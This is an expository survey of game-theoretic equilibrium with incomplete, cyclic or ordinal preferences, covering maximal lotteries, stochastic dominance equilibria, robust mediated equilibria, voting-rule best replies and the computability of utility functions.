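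- Each player's possible actions form a closed, bounded and convex set. The others' choices may limit which of these actions are available to her, as prices limit what a shopper can buy. But there must always be some available action, and the set of available actions must be closed and convex and must change continuously.
- If a player strictly prefers to switch to some action, she still does after any small enough change in that action or in what everybody is currently doing.
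- A player's current action is never an average of actions to which she would strictly prefer to switch.

The last condition excludes the earlier player who wants to be as far as possible from her opponent, because when both are at ½, she would rather be at 0 or 1.

In Debreu's 1952 theorem, players choose their best replies, but a player with cyclic preferences may not have one. In their proof, Shafer and Sonnenschein instead score each action a player could switch to. The score is zero if she doesn't strictly prefer to switch. Otherwise, it is the size of the smallest change to the new action and the current profile that would end her preference for switching. These scores vary continuously, so Kakutani's theorem yields a profile in which each player's action is an average of her highest-scoring available actions.

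Suppose that Ann strictly prefers some available switch in this profile. Her highest score is then above zero, so she strictly prefers each of her highest-scoring switches to her current strategy. But her current strategy is an average of those switches, and the third condition rules out strictly preferring every one of them to their average. So no player wants to switch. The scores take the place of utilities, but they depend on where the player starts, so a switch from x to z and a switch from y to x can both score well.

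Many methods of finding equilibria use the slope of each player's utility function. Sultana and Valecha (2023), in *Variational Reformulation of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems with Non-ordered Preferences*, instead use the directions that point away from everything the player prefers to her current action. Yannelis and Prabhakar (1983) note in *Existence of Maximal Elements and Equilibria in Linear Topological Spaces* that the 1975 proof doesn't work with infinitely many goods, because taking averages can then destroy the continuity that the proof relies on. They use a different method to prove that an equilibrium exists.

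Price competition violates the second condition, because a firm's sales can jump when its price changes by a penny. Following work that Philip Reny began in 1999, economists have found weaker conditions that also allow incomplete and cyclic preferences. Roughly, they require that whenever a profile is not an equilibrium, at least one player has a change of strategy that remains an improvement if the others change theirs slightly. For example, a firm losing its customers to a rival could undercut the rival by ten cents, and its price would still be lower if the rival then cut its own by a penny.

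### Lotteries over a cycle

The party's three policies don't form a convex set, so Shafer and Sonnenschein's theorem doesn't apply to them. The lotteries over those policies do form a convex set, but we still need a rule for how the party compares lotteries. The rule can't be expected utility, because no assignment of utilities to the policies can represent a cyclic preference. Suppose instead that the party imagines drawing one policy independently from each of two lotteries, and prefers the lottery that is more likely to give it the policy it likes better.

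The lottery that gives each policy a probability of ⅓ ties with every other lottery. If the other lottery produces x, the equal lottery is equally likely to produce z, which is better, y, which is worse, or x. It is also as likely to do better as worse if the other lottery produces y or z.

The lottery that gives x, y and z equal probabilities is also the only one that no other lottery beats. Suppose a lottery gives x, y and z with probabilities a, b and c. Choosing x for certain beats it if b is greater than c, because x is better than y and worse than z. In the same way, y beats it if c is greater than a, and z beats it if a is greater than b. At least one of these inequalities must hold unless all three probabilities are equal.

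A lottery that no other lottery beats is called a maximal lottery, and some theorists recommend using one to decide elections. A maximal lottery always exists when there are finitely many options. The proof uses a zero-sum game in which two people each name an option and whoever names the better one wins. Because the game is symmetric, von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that each person has a mixed strategy that wins at least as often as it loses, whatever the other does, and this strategy is a maximal lottery.

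Preferences of this kind also satisfy Shafer and Sonnenschein's conditions. If several lotteries are preferred to a given lottery, any average of them is too, and no lottery is preferred to itself. So every finite game has a mixed equilibrium if players compare lotteries in this way, even if they rank outcomes in cycles. Alcantud and Alós-Ferrer prove in *Choice-Nash Equilibria* (2002) that equilibria exist for a wider family of preferences, in which some comparisons can count for more than others.

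The simple version, in which every comparison counts equally, is hard to defend as a general account of risk. Someone who ranks A above B and B above C must be indifferent between B and an even chance of A and C, however bad C is. The rule can also create cycles among lotteries when the ranking of outcomes has none. Suppose a player ranks nine outcomes from 1 (the worst) to 9 (the best). One lottery gives equal chances of 2, 4 and 9, a second gives equal chances of 1, 6 and 8, and a third gives equal chances of 3, 5 and 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9.

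### Games in which players take turns

If players cannot randomise, a finite game may have no Nash equilibrium even when their preferences are complete and transitive, as Matching Pennies shows. Players with such preferences always have an equilibrium if they move one at a time and can see all earlier moves. *Acyclicity of Preferences, Nash Equilibria, and Subgame Perfect Equilibria* (Le Roux, 2007) proves that every finite game of this sequential kind has a Nash equilibrium if and only if no player's strict preferences form a cycle. Under the same condition, every such game also has a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the players' plans remain an equilibrium from any point in the game onwards. Le Roux checked the proof by computer.

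If a player's preferences contain a cycle, we can build a game with no equilibrium by having that player choose among the outcomes in the cycle, like the political party. Whatever the player chooses, they prefer another available outcome. If there are no cycles, we can extend each player's preferences to a complete ranking and solve the game by backward induction. This gives a subgame perfect equilibrium for the completed rankings. It is still an equilibrium under the players' real preferences, because completing a ranking never removes a reason to switch.

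Backward induction can lead a player to overlook a plan she prefers unless she completes her preferences first. Suppose Ann can keep her job or resign, and if she resigns she can become a teacher or a nurse. She would rather be a nurse than keep her job, but she can't compare teaching with either. Working backwards, she first considers what she would do after resigning. She has no preference between teaching and nursing, so she might settle on teaching. She then compares teaching with keeping her job, again has no preference, and might stay, even though she would rather resign and become a nurse. If she first adds teaching to her ranking, in any position, backward induction leads her to resign. She becomes a teacher if she ranked teaching first, and otherwise a nurse.

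*From winning strategy to Nash equilibrium* (Le Roux, 2018) gives a more general way to prove that a two-player game has a pure equilibrium. The method relabels every outcome as a win for either Ann or Bob. If every possible relabeling gives one of them a winning strategy, the original game has a pure equilibrium for any preferences that limit how many times in a row a player can move to a better outcome. Incomplete preferences can satisfy this condition, but cyclic ones can't. The method fails for Matching Pennies, in which neither player has a winning strategy. It also seems to fail with three players.

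Computer scientists study similar questions in games that can go on forever. The players move a token around a network of points, and each player has preferences over the paths the token might take. These games may have no equilibrium even when every player can rank all the paths without cycles. Suppose a single player wants to reach a goal as late as possible, but ranks never reaching it as the worst outcome. If she can always go round a loop once more before reaching the goal, she has no best plan, so the game has no equilibrium.

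*Games with ω-Automatic Preference Relations* (Bruyère and Raskin, 2025) describes each player's preferences by a simple machine that reads two paths side by side and determines whether the player prefers the second. This covers many kinds of goals, and the preferences need not be complete or transitive. If a game has an equilibrium, it has one in which the players need only a limited memory of past moves. With a fixed number of players, an algorithm can decide in exponential time whether an equilibrium exists, but probably not much faster. An equilibrium always exists if each player's preferences are transitive and depend only on which of finitely many classes each path belongs to. The player who delays reaching her goal would need infinitely many classes, because every extra step makes a difference to her.

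Robots with a list of tasks usually cannot rank every outcome. A path might take a robot to the kitchen, the living room, both or neither, and its designers may have no view about which room matters more. *Nash Equilibrium in Games on Graphs with Incomplete Preferences* (Kulkarni, Fu and Topcu, 2024) shows that a game between two players with goals like these always has an equilibrium. Since a path can satisfy several goals at once, one player can sometimes help the other without making its own outcome worse. Which equilibria they reach can depend on whether they are willing to help in this way, and the helper's preferences don't determine whether it will.

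## Equilibrium in mixed strategies from rankings alone

Suppose we know how Ann ranks every outcome of a game but nothing about her attitude to risk. The preferences over lotteries that we can infer from her ranking are then incomplete. We know she prefers any gamble on her two best outcomes to any gamble on her two worst, but not whether she would give up her second-best outcome for a chance of the best.

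Cruz and Simaan (2000), in *Ordinal games and generalized Nash and Stackelberg solutions*, argued that for many problems in politics and engineering, nobody can write down an adequate payoff function. In their games, each player ranks their own actions for each choice the others could make, and aims for an action of a given rank. If every player aims for their first choice, the solution is a pure Nash equilibrium, which may not exist. The following game, from Conitzer, has no pure Nash equilibrium. The numbers are ranks, with 4 the best.

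| Uneven pennies | Bob: Left | Bob: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: Top** | 4, 1 | 2, 3 |
| **Ann: Bottom** | 1, 4 | 3, 2 |

As in Matching Pennies, one player wants to switch whatever the players choose, but here each player prefers one win to the other and one loss to the other. If we treat the ranks as utilities, in equilibrium Ann plays Top with probability ½ and Bob plays Left with probability ¼. With other utilities that give the same ranking, each probability could be anything strictly between 0 and 1.

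### Comparisons that hold for every utility function

One lottery stochastically dominates another if, for every outcome, it is at least as likely to give that outcome or something better. Everyone who ranks the outcomes this way then weakly prefers the first lottery, whatever their utilities. If the first lottery doesn't dominate the second, it is less likely than the second to give some outcome x or better, and someone who cares only about getting at least x prefers the second.

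In the coordination game, suppose Bob chooses B with probability 0.4. Choosing C gives Ann a 60% chance of (C, C), her best outcome, while choosing B gives her a 40% chance of (B, B), her second best, so C is better for any utilities consistent with her ranking. If Bob chooses B with probability 0.7, neither of Ann's lotteries dominates the other, so we can't tell from her ranking which she prefers.

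We can define a best reply as a strategy that no other strategy dominates. The idea goes back to Peter Fishburn's *Non-cooperative stochastic dominance games* (1978). In *Stochastic dominance equilibria in two-person noncooperative games* (2005), Perea ý Monsuwé, Peters and colleagues proved that such equilibria exist and described them in terms of the utilities that fit the rankings. In the coordination game, the equilibria are (B, B), (C, C) and every pair of mixed strategies in which both players choose B with a probability strictly between ½ and 1. Each of these mixed pairs is the usual mixed equilibrium for some utilities. In uneven pennies, every pair of strategies in which both players randomise is an equilibrium, so the theory predicts that they will randomise but not with what probabilities.

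We can narrow the predictions by assuming that the players are cautious. Perea ý Monsuwé and colleagues also use stricter forms of dominance, which correspond to greater aversion to risk. In the limit, each player puts all the weight on an action that makes the opponent's worst outcome as good as possible, among the actions still in use. If Bob dreads (Top, Left), for example, he will play Left only if Top is very unlikely, so in a mixed equilibrium Ann must almost always play Bottom, even though she has no wish to protect Bob. For the same reason, Bob must almost always play Right. *The Effect of Changes in Risk Attitude on Strategic Behavior* (2016) reports that in typical two-player games, all Nash equilibria are close to pure if the players are extremely averse to risk or extremely fond of it, and that the players' rankings of pure profiles are then enough to describe the limit. This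 gives definite predictions, but only for people with extreme attitudes to risk.

### Actions that no utilities could justify

Ann's rankings may be enough to rule out an action, even if they don't determine how often she will choose it, but they aren't always enough. Suppose that a gives her the best outcome when Bob plays L and the worst when he plays R, b does the opposite, and c gives her the middle outcome either way. If her utilities for the three outcomes are 3, 1 and 0, a coin toss between a and b averages 1.5 whatever Bob does, while c gives her only 1, so c is never a best reply. If they are 3, 2 and 0, c is her best reply when L and R are equally likely, because it gives her 2 while a and b each average 1.5. Both sets of utilities fit the same rankings, so the rankings alone don't exclude c.

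Börgers (1993), in *Pure Strategy Dominance*, characterised the actions that are best replies for some belief and some utilities that fit the ranking. We can rule out an action exactly when, for every set of opposing actions Ann might consider possible, some other pure action is never worse against that set and sometimes better. This other action can differ from set to set. Suppose d pays $20 against L and $10 against R, a pays $20 against both, and b pays $30 against L and nothing against R. Neither a nor b is better than d against both L and R. But Ann prefers a to d if she thinks R is possible, and prefers b to d if she is sure of L, so d is never a best reply.

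Cheng and Börgers (2023), in *Dominance and Optimality*, prove similar results for a wide range of dominance concepts. Under certain assumptions, every undominated choice is optimal in some situation.

*Revealing Sequential Rationality and Forward Induction* (Guarino, 2023) extends Börgers's approach to games in which players move in turn and draw conclusions from each other's earlier moves. For instance, if Ann turned down a guaranteed $2 to stay in a game, Bob can infer that she expects more than $2 from it. In games where everyone sees all earlier moves and there are no relevant ties in the players' rankings, repeatedly eliminating unjustifiable strategies leaves only the backward induction outcome. Guarino suggests that experimenters could use the method to test whether subjects are rational without assuming anything about their attitudes to risk, which may differ between games and lotteries.

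### Conitzer's robust mediated equilibrium

So far, a strategy has been accepted if some utilities that fit the rankings justify it. Conitzer instead looks for equilibria that hold under all such utilities. A mixed Nash equilibrium rarely does, because a small change in the players' utilities usually ends the indifference it depends on. Conitzer therefore adds a mediator with no stake in the game. Each player can choose their own action or let the mediator choose it. If everyone accepts the mediator, it draws an action profile from an agreed distribution p. If only player i refuses, it draws the others' actions from a distribution qᵢ intended to punish i.

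The distributions form a robust mediated equilibrium if, for every player i, every utility function uᵢ that fits i's ranking, and every action aᵢ that i could take after refusing,

the average of uᵢ under p ≥ the average of uᵢ when i plays aᵢ and the others play according to qᵢ.

By the argument about thresholds above, this is the same as saying that p stochastically dominates whatever lottery i could get by refusing.

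In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the mediator can choose (Quiet, Quiet) and punish a suspect who refuses by having the other one fink. Whatever the refusing suspect then does, the outcome is worse for that suspect than (Quiet, Quiet), so cooperation is robust. In both three-by-three games where the mixed equilibrium depended on player 1's utilities, the players can safely settle on (Top, Center), with Right and Bottom as punishments.

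In Matching Pennies, p must be random. The mediator gives each player an even chance of winning, and punishes a player who refuses by having the opponent show Head or Tail with equal probability. A player who refuses still has an even chance of winning, so nobody gains by refusing. In a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma with four actions each, Conitzer shows that the agreed play and the punishments must both be random and must differ.

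Uneven pennies has no robust mediated equilibrium. Bob can always avoid (Top, Left), his worst outcome, by playing Right. So p can't include it, because he would otherwise refuse whenever he cared only about avoiding it. In the same way, p can't include (Bottom, Left), Ann's worst outcome, because she can avoid it by playing Top. But (Top, Left) is Ann's best outcome and (Bottom, Left) is Bob's, so neither player ever gets their best outcome under p. Since the punishments must not leave them any chance of it either, Bob must punish Ann by always playing Right, and Ann must punish Bob by always playing Top.

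When Bob plays Right, Ann can reply with Bottom and be sure of her second-best outcome. She will refuse p unless it always gives her at least that, which leaves only (Bottom, Right). But when Ann plays Top, Bob can reply with Right and be sure of his second-best outcome, which leaves only (Top, Right), so no p satisfies both players.

Every pure Nash equilibrium is robust, because the mediator can use the same actions as the punishment. For other games with complete rankings, a single linear program determines whether a robust equilibrium exists and finds one if it does. It needs one constraint for each player, action and outcome, requiring p to be at least as likely as refusal to lead to that outcome or a better one. If the rankings have gaps, there may be too many constraints to list, but a standard network-flow algorithm quickly finds a constraint that a proposed solution violates. We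 can also add known preferences between particular lotteries without making the problem hard. The problem becomes coNP-hard if we know only statements such as "she prefers x to y or z to w", because we can encode difficult logic problems in lists of such statements.

Players can do without the mediator if they play the game repeatedly and punish anyone who departs from the agreement. They may then have even more ways to cooperate. Suppose Ann has a favourite colour (red, blue or green) that Bob doesn't know, and in each round she gets 1 if she names it and Bob names a different one, and 0 otherwise. If Bob picks colours with fixed probabilities, he names at least one colour no more than a third of the time. If that colour is Ann's favourite, she can average at least ⅔. But if he always names the colour she named in the last round, she can average no more than about ½. This punishment is harsher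 because Bob learns about her preferences from her actions. It works only if he can see those actions and her favourite stays the same.

The drawback of requiring robustness is that equilibria may not exist, and that the players must have a mediator or play the game repeatedly. Conitzer's results therefore don't apply to a game played once without a mediator.

### Possibilities instead of probabilities

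Another approach keeps to a single game and drops the probabilities. *Equilibria in Ordinal Games* (Ben Amor, Fargier and Sabbadin, 2017) gives the example of an established firm and a newcomer that must each choose packaging X or Y. The established firm wants the packaging to match, and the newcomer wants it to differ. Each firm grades the outcomes from 0 to 4, with the established firm's grade listed first.

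| Packaging game | Newcomer: X | Newcomer: Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Established firm: X** | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| **Established firm: Y** | 1, 3 | 2, 0 |

As in the coordination game, treating these grades as cardinal utilities would make the mixed equilibrium depend on the numbers we happened to choose.

Ben Amor and colleagues replace each mixed strategy with a plan that grades every action from 0 to 4 by how seriously the player is considering it. At least one action must get a 4. An action profile is as plausible as its least plausible action. Each player judges a plan by its worst outcome, but an outcome with plausibility k counts as at least 4 − k, so a bad outcome matters less if it is implausible. In equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own grades.

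To find an equilibrium, give every action a 4 and let the players take turns to lower the grades of actions that hold them back. The newcomer's plan is initially worth 0, because both firms might choose Y. By lowering its grade for Y to 2, the newcomer makes (Y, Y) count as 2, and the plan is then worth 2. The established firm now gains by lowering its own grade for Y to 2 as well, and after that neither firm can do better. (Ben Amor and colleagues stop when the newcomer has lowered Y to 3. But its plan is then worth only 1, and it could get 2 by committing to X.)

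The grades only ever go down, so this procedure always ends, and does so quickly. Every finite game therefore has an equilibrium of this kind. In the only equilibrium of Matching Pennies, however, both players consider both actions fully possible and value their plans as if they were sure to lose.

The method also uses more than the players' rankings, because it compares grades for outcomes with grades for plausibility. Suppose we lower the newcomer's grade for (X, X) from 2 to 1. The newcomer still ranks the four outcomes in the same order, but its plan in the equilibrium above is now worth only 1, and it could get 2 by committing to Y. To use the method, we must be able to compare how good one outcome is with how implausible another is, which is arguably stranger than asking which of two lotteries someone prefers.

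Villalobos, in *Discrete Game Theory*, avoids that question by replacing mixed strategies with plain sets of actions. One set is better than another only if each of its actions is better than every action in the other set, whatever the opponent does. A program starts with all the actions, removes those that are worse in such comparisons, and always ends at an equilibrium. This method requires only rankings, but it removes no actions in games like Matching Pennies.

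### Voting on a best reply

Gemp and colleagues keep ordinary probabilities and look for a new way to choose a best reply. Their players need only context-ordinal preferences, so Ann never has to compare outcomes in which Bob takes different actions.

Ann has a ranking of her own actions for each action Bob might take. Each ranking counts as a vote, weighted by the probability that Bob takes that action. A voting rule then picks a winner, which is Ann's best reply. If several actions tie, any mixture of them is a best reply, and some rules choose a particular mixture. With more than two players, there is one vote for each combination of the others' actions. A list of mixed strategies, one for each player, is a context-ordinal Nash equilibrium if each strategy is a best reply, in this sense, to the others.

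For example, suppose Bob plays rock 25% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 45%, and Ann prefers winning to drawing and drawing to losing. His "rock" votes for paper first, then rock, then scissors. The Borda rule gives an action 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second and 0 for each third. Rock gets

0.25 × 1 + 0.30 × 0 + 0.45 × 2 = 1.15 points,

against 1.05 for scissors and 0.80 for paper, so Ann should play rock.

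If we compare the actions in pairs instead, rock does better than scissors 70% of the time, scissors does better than paper 75% of the time, and paper does better than rock 55% of the time. No action beats both of the others, but there is a maximal lottery, which no other lottery beats. It plays rock with probability 50%, paper with 40% and scissors with 10%. Unlike an expected-utility player, Ann has a positive reason to randomise in exactly these proportions.

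The proof that an equilibrium exists uses Kakutani's theorem, as Nash's 1950 note did. By definition, an admissible rule counts any mixture of best replies as a best reply, so we need to check only that a limit of best replies is also a best reply. Suppose the votes shift gradually from favouring action a to favouring b. The winner jumps from a to b, but at the tie both actions and all their mixtures win, so the condition holds. Gemp and colleagues list several kinds of rule that meet it, including Borda, maximal lotteries and rules based on grades. For other rules, they smooth out the jumps by slightly perturbing the votes at random, which guarantees that the perturbed game has an equilibrium.

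If each vote contained Ann's utilities and the rule added them up, the winner would be the action with the highest expected utility. Ordinary Nash equilibrium is therefore a special case in which the voters give scores instead of rankings.

### What a voting rule assumes

The rules can disagree even in very small games. Suppose Bob plays L with probability 55% and R with probability 45%, and Ann ranks her three actions as follows.

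| Bob's action | Probability | Ann's ranking | Borda points for a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **L** | 55% | a, b, c | 2, 1, 0 |
| **R** | 45% | b, c, a | 0, 2, 1 |

The average scores are 1.10 for a, 1.45 for b and 0.45 for c, so Borda picks b. But a is better than each of the other two 55% of the time, so majority comparison picks a.

Either choice could be right. If Ann has expected-utility preferences, she should choose a over b exactly when

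0.55 × (her gain from a over b against L) > 0.45 × (her gain from b over a against R).

The first gain must be at least about 82% of the second. Under Borda scoring, the first gain is half the second, because a is one place above b in the first ranking and two places below b in the second. Under majority comparison, the two gains are equal. Ann's rankings don't justify either assumption about the sizes of the gains.

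Gemp and colleagues point out that Borda and other positional rules turn a context-ordinal game into an ordinary game with payoffs. We can write 2, 1 and 0 in each column of Ann's table and look for Nash equilibria as usual. Borda therefore brings utilities back. They no longer depend on how we number the outcomes, since we always calculate them from the ranking in the same way. But they describe Ann's attitude to risk only if her actions are evenly spaced.

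They also depend on which other actions are available. In the example, c is worse than b whatever Bob does, so Ann should never play it. But deleting c changes Ann's best reply from b to a, because a then gets 0.55 Borda points and b gets 0.45. Suppose Bob prefers R when Ann plays a and L when she plays b. In the equilibrium under Borda, he plays L with probability ⅔ if c is available and ½ if it isn't, even though Ann never plays c. This violates Crescenzi's requirement that deleting strictly dominated actions leave the solutions unchanged. Nash equilibrium with any fixed utilities satisfies this requirement.

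Maximal lotteries do better on this test, since whether a beats b in a direct comparison doesn't depend on c. In this game Bob plays L with probability ½ whether or not c is available. But the rule ignores how strongly Ann prefers one outcome to another. It would pick a even if a were barely better than b against L and far worse against R.

All the rules give a poor result in the coordination game. With only two actions, Borda and majority comparison both have Ann choose whichever action Bob is more likely to choose, so in the mixed equilibrium both players choose B with probability ½. C then gives Ann an even chance of her best outcome, while B gives her an even chance of her second best. C is better for every utility function that fits her full ranking, so the mixed equilibrium is not a Nash equilibrium for any such utilities. The rules treat B and C as tied because a context-ordinal game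 doesn't include Ann's preference for (C, C) over (B, B).

Pure equilibria never depend on such comparisons, but here the comparisons limit how large Ann's gains from matching can be. Gemp and colleagues note that Borda and maximal lotteries never select a stochastically dominated strategy. However, they define dominance using only Ann's rankings against each of Bob's actions, so this property doesn't rule out the equilibrium here.

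Gemp and colleagues use principles from the theory of elections to choose between voting rules. No single vote should always decide the result, since an action that Bob almost never takes could then determine Ann's reply. If Ann ranks one action above another against everything Bob might do, the rule should too. The rule should treat exact copies of an action alike, and adding a copy shouldn't distort the result, as it can under Borda.

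These principles are sensible, but they don't determine how much each vote should count. In an election, we might count votes equally to be fair to the voters. Here the votes belong to Bob's possible actions, so fairness is no reason to count them equally, and Ann may care a great deal what she does against L and hardly at all what she does against R.

Borda has a better justification as a guess about utilities. Suppose an adviser knows Ann's rankings but not her utilities, and thinks her payoffs against each of Bob's actions are equally likely to be any numbers between 0 and 1. Three such numbers, in order, average ¼, ½ and ¾, so the payoffs the adviser expects for Ann are evenly spaced and the best advice is to follow Borda. That may be reasonable for someone advising a stranger, but Ann would do better to consult her own feelings about risk.

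### How costly a wrong guess can be

If the players have utilities, we can ask how much they might lose by following a voting rule. Suppose Ann's payoffs are never negative and, against each of Bob's actions, the payoffs to all her actions add up to 1. In the example above, she might care only about playing a against L and be almost indifferent among her actions against R. She would then lose about 0.55 by choosing b instead of a. Or she might be almost indifferent between a and b against L, and get nothing against R except from b. She would then lose about 0.45 by choosing a instead of b. If she chose a with probability 55% and b otherwise, she could never lose more than about 0.25.

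This is why rules that randomise can give better guarantees. According to Gemp and colleagues, there are rules whose worst loss, over all games with k actions and totals of 1, is at least ¼ but no more than

½ × (1 − 1/k²),

or about 0.44 with three actions. In most games the totals differ from one column to another. If the smallest is m and the largest is M, and the rule's worst loss with totals of 1 is d, they prove that Ann loses at most

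(M − m) + m × d.

We can improve on this by adding a fixed amount to every payoff in a column, which changes neither her losses nor the equilibria. If we raise every column's total to M, the first term disappears, and she loses at most M × d.

Even so, these guarantees are weak. Gemp and colleagues also consider two players who repeatedly reply to each other's past play using a suitable voting rule. They show that if the totals are all 1, neither player could eventually gain more than ¾ by switching from their average strategy. The same method lowers this bound to ½ when the players know their utilities. Since no payoff is greater than 1, a possible gain of ¾ is large, though the typical gain may be far smaller than the worst case.

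### Elections for a group leader

Gemp and colleagues tested the idea on data from 115 online elections with 460 participants. Each group of four elected a leader, whose score on a quiz determined what the group earned. Participants said how much they wanted to lead, from 0 to 10, and ranked the other three. The two who gave the highest numbers became candidates, and the rankings submitted by the other two decided between them, with ties broken at random. Each person therefore had 11 × 6 = 66 possible actions. Participants separately reported how they ranked all four members as leader, so the researchers could work out each participant's preferences among the 66 actions, given what the others had done.

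When maximal lotteries are used to deal with the random ties, about 30% of the elections were in pure equilibrium. In the rest, at least one person could have done better by acting differently. For example, a participant called Koala volunteered keenly and was elected, despite ranking two of the others above itself. If Koala had shown less interest, those two would have been the candidates.

Gemp and colleagues take this as a sign that people weren't voting optimally. But an equilibrium requires each person to play a best reply to the others' actual choices, which the participants couldn't see. The instructions also told them that ranking the others truthfully was in their interest. The 30% may be slightly too low, because the test relied on random samples and, in Koala's election, wrongly flagged another participant who was already playing a best reply.

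The study shows that we can look for equilibria in real data without asking anyone for utilities. It is a less demanding test of the new definition because the researchers assumed that nobody had randomised and, apart from the random ties, rankings were already enough to identify a pure equilibrium.

The other application compares AI systems that play Atari video games. One player picks a system, and an opponent picks the game on which it will do worst. Scores from different games aren't comparable, so it is natural to rank the systems separately on each game. Gemp and colleagues gave each system one of four grades on every game and found that one called Rainbow was strongest even against an opponent who chose the games. The data contain no comparisons between columns, so anyone using a method that requires a common scale would have to invent one.

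## Recovering utilities by questions and from observed play

Maximal lotteries, Borda scores and plausibility grades all assume something about attitudes to risk that isn't in the players' rankings. The alternative is to find out the players' utilities by asking them questions or watching them play, which is slow and sometimes impossible.

### When no suitable numbers exist

Even complete and transitive preferences may have no utility function when there are infinitely many options. We saw this with Debreu's example of a person who ranks pairs of numbers by the first number and uses the second to break ties. Economists call such preferences lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way.

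Varma (1989), in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, criticizes a finance textbook by Eugene Fama and Merton Miller for saying that completeness and transitivity are enough for a utility function to exist. Varma adds that one may not exist even if the options are amounts of a single good. For a similar example, suppose Ann wants her thermostat as close to 20 degrees as possible and, of two settings equally close, prefers the warmer. Then she prefers 21 to 19, 20.5 to 19.5, and so on for every distance from 20. A utility function would need a separate gap between the utilities of each pair, and, as in Debreu's example, the number line doesn't have room for that many gaps.

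Debreu also found exactly which rankings have a utility function. *Asymmetry of Risk and Value of Information* (2014) states the condition. A ranking has a utility function if and only if we can choose a list of options, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, such that whenever one option outside the list is better than another outside it, some option on the list is strictly between them. Ann's ranking fails because nothing is strictly between 19 and 21, or between any other two settings equally far from 20. The list would therefore need at least one setting at every distance from 20, and there are too many distances to number this way.

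Debreu's best-known theorem gives a condition that is easier to check. *An Axiom for Concavifiable Preferences in View of Alt's Theory* (2021) states it roughly as follows. Suppose the options form a connected space, and some numbered list of options comes arbitrarily close to every option. Then complete, transitive and continuous preferences over the options have a continuous utility function. (Debreu published the result in 1954 and corrected a mistake in his proof ten years later.) Ann's preferences are not continuous, because she prefers 21 to 19 but prefers 19 to any setting slightly above 21, such as 21.01.

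A real thermostat has a limited number of settings, so Ann's preferences over those settings do have a utility function. Incomplete preferences have no utility function even in finite games, because any two numbers can be compared. *Rethinking Arrow–Debreu* (2025) notes that only complete and transitive preferences can have one. We can describe incomplete preferences with a set of functions instead. *Order-theoretic models for decision-making* (Hack, 2023) studies how well one or several functions can capture an ordering.

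A questionnaire can hide this problem. Aumann's cocoa drinker had no preference between a cup of cocoa and a lottery between tea and coffee if the chance of tea was between 40% and 60%. If we make her choose every time, her answers will lead us to some number in that range, and we will take it for her utility for cocoa, although another number in the range would describe her just as well.

### Utilities that no program can compute

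A proof that a utility function exists may not tell us how to find it. The difficulty begins with numbers like √2, which have infinitely many digits. A computer can store such a number as a program that produces as many digits as we ask for. If two of these numbers differ, comparing their digits will eventually show it. But if they agree for the first million digits, they may still differ in the next. Similarly, a program may be able to confirm that Ann prefers one option to another but never that she is indifferent between them.

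*A recursive counterexample to Debreu's theorem* (Bridges and Richman, 1991) shows that the theorem can fail if "a utility function exists" must mean that a program can compute it. *The Constructive Theory of Preference Relations on a Locally Compact Space 2* (Bridges, 1994) studies related problems, such as calculating the distance from an option to the set of options that a person likes at least as much as some other option.

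Richter and Wong (1996), in *Computability of Preference, Utility, and Demand*, prove a more positive result for an ordinary shopper. They consider bundles of goods whose quantities a program can compute, and assume that another program can confirm any strict preference between bundles. The shopper then has a utility function that a program can compute. Since this result and the counterexample are both theorems, their assumptions about the options or the preferences must differ.

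Debreu's construction would require the program to recognise indifference, so Richter and Wong use only strict preferences. They list bundles with fractional quantities, no two of them equally good, and assign each a fraction between 0 and 1, with larger fractions for bundles the shopper prefers. To find the utility of a new bundle, the program compares it with everything on the list, running many comparisons at once so that it never gets stuck on one. Each listed bundle it finds to be better gives an upper limit on the utility, and each it finds to be worse gives a lower limit. The program stops when the limits are close enough together.

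Richter and Wong also show that preferences of this kind are always continuous, which excludes lexicographic ones. Lexicographic preferences over computable quantities still have a utility function. We can number the programs, and therefore the quantities they compute, so Debreu's argument about gaps no longer applies. But no program can compute this utility function, because the preferences would then have to be continuous.

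In *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, Lopez-Wild proves a similar result for lotteries. The usual proof of the expected-utility theorem shows that some chance of Paris is as good as Rome, but it doesn't compute that chance. Lopez-Wild computes it as accurately as we like from the player's strict preferences, by finding which chances of Paris are better than Rome and which are worse. The result gives no bound on how long this takes.

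Both results assume that the player's preferences already exist. Prasad (2023), in *Expected Utility from a Constructive Viewpoint*, considers someone whose preferences depend on facts that nobody has yet established, such as whether P = NP. Suppose Ann can have shares in one of two companies. She would prefer the first if she knew that P = NP and the second if she knew that P ≠ NP. She can't compare them now, but she isn't indifferent, because either answer would give her a preference.

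In Prasad's theory, anything we say about Ann now must remain true when she learns more. Giving the two shares equal utilities would mean that she is indifferent, and giving them different utilities would mean that she prefers one. Either could turn out to be false, so no utilities represent her, although her preferences satisfy suitably adapted versions of the usual axioms. Prasad recovers the theorem by adding an assumption that excludes Ann. Roughly, a player must already be able either to name two lotteries, one of which she prefers to the other, or to say that she is indifferent among all lotteries.

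The obvious reply is that Ann should assign a probability to P = NP and average over the two cases, as Savage would have recommended. Prasad leaves to another paper whether unproved mathematics can be treated this way. For a game theorist, the reply is probably good enough if Ann is willing to name a probability.

Even if we can compute utilities to any accuracy, we may not be able to compute an exact equilibrium from them. Crook and Pauly (2021), in *The Weihrauch degree of finding Nash equilibria in multiplayer games*, point out that there are algorithms for whole-number payoffs, but none that works for all payoffs known only through better and better approximations. The problem arises even with one player and two options. If the options are equally good, the approximations may never show that either is at least as good as the other. This hardly matters in practice, because if the payoffs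 differ by less than a thousandth, Ann loses less than a thousandth by picking the worse option. People make much bigger errors when they answer questions about their preferences.

### The standard gamble

The usual way to measure utilities is the standard gamble, which follows the proof of the expected-utility theorem. For each outcome, we find the probability p at which the person is indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst outcome otherwise. We then use p as the outcome's utility.

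People find it hard to name such a chance directly, so an interviewer usually narrows it down. Suppose the outcomes are Paris, Rome and a remote village, and Ann's utility for Rome is 0.7. She chooses Rome over a gamble that gives her a 50% chance of Paris and otherwise the village. She takes the gamble when the chance of Paris is 75%, but chooses Rome again when it is 62.5%. Each answer halves the range, so after ten questions we know the utility to within a thousandth.

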